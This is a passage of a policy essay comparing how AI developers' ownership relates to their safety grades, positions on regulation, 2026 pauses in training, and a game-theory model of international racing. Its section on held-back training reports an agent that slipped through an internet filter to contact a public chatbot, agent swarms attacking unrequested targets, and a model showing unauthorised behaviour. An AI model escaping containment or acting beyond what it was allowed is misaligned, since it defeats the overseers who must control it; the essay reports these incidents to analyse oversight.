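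The three developers with the highest grades also have the most capable models. They can afford large testing teams, and their models have more dangerous abilities to test for. This could explain why Google DeepMind ranks so far above Mistral, but not why Meta, which is also very rich, ranks well below Anthropic.

xAI was founded only in 2023, so it has had less time to build up safety work. But Anthropic published its first safety policy about two years after it was founded, and Meta is older than both.

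Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay for reliability. Meta and xAI run social networks, where harm to children and fake images are more likely. This lowers their grades for current harms, regardless of who owns them.

The five American developers' grades have at least six possible explanations, including ownership. No statistical method can separate these explanations with only five grades, because many combinations of them would fit equally well.

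Comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI gives some evidence, though weak, about whether a protective structure improves safety. DeepMind's managers wanted such a structure and Alphabet refused it, while OpenAI's founders got one. If the structure mattered a great deal, OpenAI should score much higher on safety. With the governance domain excluded, it scores only about 0.1 higher, which is a third of the step from C to C+. The comparison may understate the structure's effect, because DeepMind has Google's wealth behind it while OpenAI has to raise money from outside investors.

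Changes over time also suggest that other things matter more than who controls a developer. Meta had an F in the index's 2024 edition, according to the United Nations University, and has since risen to a D+ with Zuckerberg in control throughout. The experts noticed a change in its attitude to risk after a leadership reshuffle. xAI, with Musk in charge throughout, went from a D- in 2024 to a D in late 2025 and an F in 2026. OpenAI kept its C+ in the first edition after its restructuring and slipped to a C in the second, though its score of 2.28 was just 0.02 short of a C+.

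Supporters of mission-protecting ownership can reply that the labels are too crude. Their argument was about directors with nothing to gain, and ownership by a charity doesn't guarantee that. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. If OpenAI's record is no better than Google DeepMind's, that may be because OpenAI isn't a good example of disinterested control. That leaves Anthropic as the only clear example, and nobody can separate the effect of its Trust from that of its founders.

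The best-supported difference is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test and publish more than the other six companies, even when governance is left out of the comparison. Ownership can't explain this gap, because Google DeepMind has the same type of ownership as Meta and xAI. At most, ownership may help explain Anthropic's smaller lead over OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and despite that lead Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if others did not.

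## Whether the type of developer predicts support for regulation

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, it partly blamed a lack of effective regulation. A developer that fears reckless rivals has good reason to want a rule that binds them all, because it could then be careful without falling behind. If mission-protecting ownership makes developers more likely to favor such rules, OpenAI and Anthropic should support them more than Google, Meta and xAI do.

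Support for regulation can mean several things. A developer that calls for rules in general risks almost nothing, because it accepts no particular duty. Backing a specific bill is riskier, since the bill may pass and bind the developer. A developer can also pay for political campaigns for or against rules. Once a law binds it, it can comply fully, do the minimum or break the law.

Businesses in general want lighter AI rules than other groups do. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to a 2020 European Commission public consultation. Every type of group supported some mandatory rules, but businesses worried less about AI's harms and wanted laxer rules than charities, research institutes and unions did. The gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

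This fits the idea that a profit motive weakens support for regulation. But unlike a typical campaign group, OpenAI's charity controls and owns about a quarter of a business that sells AI. The study can't show whether such a charity would behave more like a campaign group or a company.

### Positions on laws and bills

California's SB 1047 would have imposed strict security duties and legal liability on frontier developers. OpenAI argued in a letter to the state legislature that the bill would hold back the industry's growth and global leadership, according to a Verge article. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google and Meta raised objections, while Musk publicly backed the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

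Two less demanding state laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 and RAISE (2025) | EU code (July 2025) | Federal rules (2026) |
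|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | Supported both | Signed | Wants tests and a power to block models, but drafted a weaker bill |
| OpenAI | Opposed | By June 2026, wanted federal law to build on both | Signed | Wants compulsory tests without a power to block |
| Google DeepMind | Google objected | Unclear | Google signed, with reservations | Its chief executive wants tests that could become a condition of release |
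| Meta | Objected | Unclear | Refused to sign | Signed the White House Accord |
| xAI | Musk backed it | Unclear | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Musk called the Google DeepMind plan a good starting point |

"Unclear" marks a gap in the evidence and doesn't mean that the developer was neutral.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with mission-protecting ownership, took different sides on SB 1047. They differed again in July 2026 over a Massachusetts bill, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and that let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

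OpenAI's position has also changed. In March 2025 it wanted a federal policy under which, as its policy chief Chris Lehane put it, "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). By June 2026 it was praising SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the foundation for a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks. That September it backed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. A charity controlled OpenAI throughout, so its type of ownership can't explain the change.

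Support for the laws that passed is weak evidence that a developer is willing to make sacrifices. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic has said that much of its compliance plan for SB 53 came from practices it had followed for years. A company in that position can support and obey the law without changing much. Compliance will be a better test when a law requires something developers don't already do.

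### Money in elections

Developers and their executives have paid for campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. It later opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups to back state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

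This spending is more revealing than a public statement because it costs money and makes enemies. Anthropic and Meta spent in the directions their ownership would suggest. OpenAI is harder to place because Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI may not have shared his aims. Still, a charity's control of the company he helps run didn't stop him from funding opposition to a sponsor of a law OpenAI later praised.

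### The proposals of mid-2026

Within six weeks in June and July 2026, the three leading American developers each published a plan for regulating their industry. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's came from their chief executives.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory outside tests of advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He argued that a government should be able to block a model that failed, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane. He had previously thought the dangers were too uncertain to justify more than disclosure rules, but Claude Mythos's hacking ability convinced him that they had arrived.

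The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay is more tentative about blocking. It offers lawmakers a range of options and suggests they could begin with a lighter approach. In the main option, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

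Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States (SiliconANGLE). The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*, 2026).

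A regulator that depends on the companies it regulates may go easy on them. Kahn cites a consulting firm that found at least 13 brokerages it thought deserved FINRA's "restricted" label, which warns investors about high-risk firms. FINRA gave the label to none in the first year after it gained the power to do so. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory.

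OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to be tested by CAISI, the government body that tested DeepSeek's models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

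Suppose that testers found that Birch, the hypothetical developer, had built a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The plans would give a government these powers:

| Plan | Who would test the model | What could happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Qualified outside evaluators or a government agency | An agency could block it or ask a court to, depending on the option lawmakers chose |
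| Hassabis's standards body (July) | The body, with government help on national security | At first Birch could release it anyway; later, failing the test would keep it off the US market |
| OpenAI's plan (June) | CAISI | Birch could release it after publishing the findings and its response, though federal agencies could not use an untested model |

OpenAI's plan is the weakest of the three at the moment of release, even though a charity controls OpenAI and an ordinary company owns Google DeepMind. Public findings might still shame Birch into waiting, or help victims sue it later. But a developer under strong race pressure could decide that the head start was worth the criticism.

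OpenAI also gave more detail on what would help developers than on how the tests would work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed that OpenAI's plan covered overriding state laws in far more detail than the test methods, danger thresholds and testing organisations that the rest of the plan depended on. Altman separately proposed an international forum that would offer countries and companies access to advanced models if they followed its rules, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

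### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It was weaker in several ways than the framework Anthropic had released in June:

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The government sets standards and explores licences; it could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
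| When the government can block a model | Options include acting on a finding of significant catastrophic risk, or on missing or poor evaluations | Only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Who decides | Several options, including an agency or a court | A federal court, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
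| State laws | Congress overrides them only with a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Congress overrides state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 |

The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could then petition the court. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

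Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires licensed evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports the main objections to Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

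Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Under the draft, Commerce could never write standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. If AI became more dangerous, stricter rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

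Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is only partly true because the draft dropped the framework's safeguards against companies seeking out a lenient evaluator. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

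After its dispute with the Pentagon and the June order against two of its models, Anthropic had reasons to fear a government with broad powers. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears unfair enforcement against itself more than a government that can't enforce rules against anyone. That fear explains the court test well. The draft also resembles Anthropic's 2024 request to limit what California could do before any harm occurred. Fear of unfair enforcement is a weaker excuse for letting evaluators certify themselves, although a hostile administration could misuse a licensing system too.

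### The White House Accord

Developers of every American type agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

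1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the staff and auditors.

The Accord created no legal duties or penalties and did not limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety.

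Developers gave up so little by signing that their signatures are almost no evidence of which ones want regulation. But ownership could affect how well the fourth layer works. Musk chooses xAI's directors, so he would also choose the members of a committee meant to be independent of him. At Anthropic, trustees with no shares elect most of the board.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks says Anthropic calls for regulation because Amodei is seeking regulatory capture, which in this debate means using safety rules to burden competitors. He argues that Anthropic exaggerates AI's risks to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

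The charge is plausible because many of the costs of following a rule don't grow with a company's size. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 3.3% for one that earns $600 million, and 20% for a start-up that earns $100 million. The largest company might welcome such a rule even if the rule didn't improve safety.

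The best evidence for capture concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about much, but both have warned the US government about these models, which compete with the closed models they sell. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw an open model or update its safeguards after release. OpenAI has warned about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which can help a rival catch up cheaply. OpenAI says it doesn't oppose openness, and it has published an open model.

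In August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. The June framework supports his claim about start-ups, because it applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would normally exempt the start-up in the example but not the company with $600 million in revenue, so a mid-sized rival could still have grounds to complain.

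Amodei's answer is less complete on open models. He favours rules that leave room for them while addressing their particular risks, but one of the framework's remedies, restricting a model already in use, wouldn't work on them. Regulators would therefore have to be stricter with open models before release. That strictness follows from the danger he describes, and it would also help Anthropic's business.

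The same rule can serve both safety and profit, so a developer's motive is easiest to identify where the two conflict. A company acting from conviction would likely accept rules that burden it more than its rivals, support the same regulatory powers in private as in public, and keep its policy positions when it gains or loses a lead. A company seeking only advantage would likely favour duties it already meets and oppose any regulatory power to stop its own models.

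By these tests, Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported the stricter Massachusetts bill, which would have exposed it to lawsuits, although it already had a system for outside reviews of its risk reports. Its own draft bill fails the test of consistency in private, because the company proposed weaker controls to lawmakers than it had proposed to the public. But the draft also let evaluators certify themselves, which a company that cared only about capture would be unlikely to propose, since it makes compliance cheaper for rivals too. The draft looks more like an attempt to protect Anthropic from the government than to shut out competitors.

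OpenAI's plan fits self-interest more closely, since it combines relief from state laws with tests that can't stop a release. But a developer that sincerely doubted whether a new agency could judge models well would propose a similar plan, and OpenAI does want CAISI to become much stronger.

### Ownership, market position and business model

Ownership is a poor explanation for developers' positions on regulation. Anthropic has supported more demanding rules than most of its rivals, as its structure would suggest. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Musk, who answers to nobody at xAI, backed it. Hassabis works for an ordinary public company, yet his plan could eventually keep a dangerous model off the market, while OpenAI's plan could not.

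A developer's market position predicts its support for regulation little better than its type does. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when ChatGPT had made it the best-known developer, though it should have welcomed the bill if leading companies wanted rules to hold back their competitors. Musk's support for the bill could fit the opposite theory, that companies that are behind want rules to slow the leaders. If market position can explain both support and opposition, it isn't much help in predicting what a company will do.

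Whether a developer's models are open or closed predicts its support for regulation somewhat better. Meta, which was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, refused to sign the EU code, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models were closed, signed it. Selling closed models also explains why OpenAI and Anthropic agree about the dangers of open models. But it can't explain why they disagreed over SB 1047 and Massachusetts, or why Google, which also sells closed models, objected to SB 1047.

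Business model is therefore the best of the three explanations, but mainly for disputes that involve open models. None of the three explains how strict a law a developer will accept. The beliefs of the people in charge may matter more. Amodei and Musk had both worried publicly about AI for years, and both came to favour SB 1047 even though their companies had almost opposite forms of ownership.

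## Whether developers slowed when they said they should

Amodei and Musk agreed again in September 2026, when both said AI development should slow down. Altman and Hassabis backed the idea the same day. A developer can start by slowing its own models without waiting for a new law, so the following months were a test of whether the companies meant what they said, and whether those with different owners behaved differently.

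### From an option to a plan

The first calls were for the ability to slow down later. In June, Anthropic published research arguing that Claude already wrote most of the new code in the company's codebase, and that the world had no tools to deliberately slow such an acceleration in AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In late July, employees of rival developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Nolan points out, they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the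 AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told her that they didn't want a pause.

The signatories turned to the government because, they said, competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

By September, company leaders wanted an actual slowdown. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI was urging one on 9 September. Three days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had become much better at building its own successors since about the summer, so progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of AI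 agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

In his view, a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

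1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check that the other side complies.

The first step doesn't slow anything down by itself, and Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

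*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the replies Berkowitz quotes set a date or a limit. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their plan was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

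In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas, whereas Anthropic's leaked October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. The same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wanted limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people.

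### What the companies held back

Developers can slow down at several stages. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, it practises tasks and earns rewards for success. A developer can also finish a model and delay its release. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have held something back:

| What the developer did | For how long | Stated reason | Did it delay a product? |
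|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its Astra models (August) | Two weeks, with later training plans also on hold | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Yes, Astra's wider release |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most advanced models (September) | 11 days | A research model got round a block on internet access | Existing products kept running |
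| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No end date given | Unauthorised behaviour | Yes |
| Anthropic held back general release of new frontier models | Until its tools for detecting misuse improved | Misuse | Yes |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model (November) | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Security and alignment | Not yet, but probably the next model |

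OpenAI was the first to slow down. In early August it paused some work on Astra and delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, a safety lead at the company, as saying it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

The second pause followed another escape. An experimental agent for looking up information found a gap in the filter that kept it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot through that gap. Reviewers received an alert within about 20 minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). That article and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) both date the escape to 20 September, but a Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier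 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September. The later date fits better with Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which describes an 11-day pause ending on 1 October.

OpenAI gave up more than eleven days. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the escape and planned a new one with stronger safeguards. But its standard for starting again wasn't very demanding. It had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it did cut off internet access during frontier training. KSL reports that three weeks after the restart, the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

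*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Artificial Analysis was ranking a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the delay set OpenAI's products back by two months at most.

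Anthropic's delay is longer and began earlier in development. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains that the company wanted time to improve its models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety and security, after moving dozens in earlier months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed failures that the company could hardly ignore.

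However, Anthropic had its own failures that summer. 北京商报 reported in September that Anthropic had responded to the breaches during its security evaluations by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and stopping non-essential training. The November delay may therefore have been partly a continuation of that response, even if no new incident prompted it.

The delay is also incomplete. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and Amodei expects them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into making models more capable, but Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 days.

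No comparable hold at Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer was publicly known by early December. A company can postpone a training run without telling anyone, so some may have slowed down. Moonshot changed what its model learned by leaving cyberattack material out of its training in October, but it isn't known to have delayed the model.

### Signs of acceleration

On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. The finding looks bad for Anthropic, whose chief executive had spent the autumn asking for a slower pace, but a comparison with the previous year can't show what changed after September. It also came out before Anthropic announced its pretraining delay. "Twice as quickly" could refer to releases, gains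 in ability or internal research, and pacing is mainly meant to slow gains in ability.

The finding helps put the delay in proportion. Suppose Anthropic now does 24 months of work, measured at last year's pace, in one year. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would still do about 21 months of work. The real loss is smaller because much of its research continued.

Anthropic also kept releasing models. According to Rojas, Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Two days after Amodei's first essay, Cheng (2026) had warned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

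These releases are weaker evidence against Anthropic than they seem. Pretraining comes months before a model goes on sale, so a delay that began in November couldn't have affected a model released that month. Any commercial effect of the delay will come in 2027, when the next generation arrives late. The releases are stronger evidence against Google, which endorsed pacing in September and isn't known to have postponed anything since.

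### Restraint, gesture or positioning

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. OpenAI can also claim restraint, since it discarded a training run and delayed a model it could have sold. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

If this is right, we should expect Anthropic to do as Amodei says and extend its delay beyond January unless its security and alignment work is good enough. We should also expect it to lengthen the 14-day wait, even if a rival overtakes the company, and expect OpenAI to pause at some point because of a risk it foresees, without an escape forcing it to.

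Critics can answer that the restraint is too small to matter. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and one company's six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to raise safety standards, which he says encourages its rivals to do both. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and at other times outsiders force it to act.

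On this reading, Anthropic will start pretraining in January regardless of how the safety work has gone, and the next Claude will arrive at about the time it would have anyway. OpenAI has said it may pause again, but its pauses will stay short and follow incidents. Neither company will accept a delay long enough for a competitor to take its customers.

A more cynical reading is that the companies were positioning themselves for investors and legislators. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Amodei's first essay appeared seven weeks before the midterm elections and about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. A reputation for caution could reassure business customers and investors who fear regulation.

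Preparing for a stock market listing would explain the essays better than the delays, since investors in a fast-growing company don't usually want its next product to be late. Altman also told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had other reasons to wait, but the decision is hard to explain as preparation for a listing.

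If positioning was the main motive, the companies should lose interest in pacing once it stops helping them. Anthropic would shorten its delays if investors complained, and OpenAI would talk more about caution as a possible 2027 listing approached. Both would support a law in principle but oppose fixed waiting periods for their own models.

The record so far best fits restraint that was real but required little sacrifice. OpenAI and Anthropic did more than Sacks predicted, and Anthropic went further than its own prospectus, which, as Mowshowitz reads it, described pacing as useful only if the whole industry did it. But neither company has yet given up anything that clearly threatens its position as a leading developer. A punctual start in January wouldn't settle the matter by itself, because it could mean either that Anthropic had finished its safety work or that it had stopped waiting, though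 embedded evaluators would be able to tell which.

### Who moved and who only agreed

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with mission-protecting ownership, are the only ones known to have held back training for safety. They also got the highest grades in the AI Safety Index, and whatever explains those grades may also explain why they held back.

Their behaviour has other plausible explanations. OpenAI had the worst known incident of the year, and would have found it hard to continue as before whoever controlled it. Both companies also disclose more than most rivals do, so outsiders are more likely to hear about their pauses.

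OpenAI stopped training in August, a month before Amodei's first essay and three months before Anthropic's pretraining delay, which doesn't fit a simple account of Anthropic leading and others following. In his second essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This may help spread testing or disclosure, but by December it had not visibly persuaded Google, Meta or xAI to delay a model.

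Musk's case shows that being free to slow down doesn't ensure that a developer will. He controls SpaceX's votes, so no shareholder could have stopped him from pausing xAI's training on the day he endorsed Amodei's essay. Hassabis endorsed it too, but he might have needed Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, to agree to a long delay.

There is also no public sign that OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust ordered any of the pauses. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself. The two structures may still have helped by protecting cautious directors from ordinary investors, but Musk and Zuckerberg have that protection too.

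## Whether governments will restrain themselves and each other

Amodei's plan relies on governments for almost everything after its first step. A government can impose a common rule on its own developers, but not on another country's. If the US government slowed down OpenAI and Anthropic, it would still need the Chinese government to do the same to Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Why countries are harder to restrain than companies

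A company that breaks a rule may face a fine or a court order. No authority can impose either on the United States or China, so an agreement between them would last only as long as both preferred it to racing. Countries also have more to lose in a race than companies do, since the winner might be able to disarm the others.

Governments would find it hard to check whether a rival was keeping its word. They can count missiles and planes, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Inspections also carry a risk, because inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, and what they see may help their own side attack it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and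 Jane Vaynman that uses this problem to explain why countries so rarely agree to control arms.

The government that regulates a country's AI developers also wants them to beat foreign rivals. An official who thinks a safety rule would let China win has a reason not to write it, even if the rule would prevent accidents.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Many critics of a halt think that each country gains by racing, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that whether this is true depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. They model two countries that want superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and that can each race or pause. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of escaping control and ruining both countries. Pausing removes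 that risk. A country that pauses can still win, so a pause is more like a delay for safety than a permanent ban.

Four numbers determine what each country should do:

- **The capability gap** is how far one country is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and the loser then gets 1 − *W*.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. At *C* = 4 it is four times as bad.
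- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, is how much luck affects who wins.

Take two equally capable countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, which are the researchers' own values for "informed enemies". If both pause, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. Each country can then expect the following:

| *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | What can last |
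|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Racing |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Either |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing |

At a cost of 1, each country does better to race whatever the other does, and at 10 each does better to pause. At 4, each does best by doing the same as its rival. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if *C* is above

(*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1 = 1.6,

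and the best reply even to a rival that races if *C* is above

(0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × 0.5 − 1 = 8.9.

When the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9, a country should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. It would need to be 79% sure when the harm is 2, 31% sure at 4 and 3% sure at 8. An agreement could therefore survive imperfect inspections if both governments feared a catastrophe enough.

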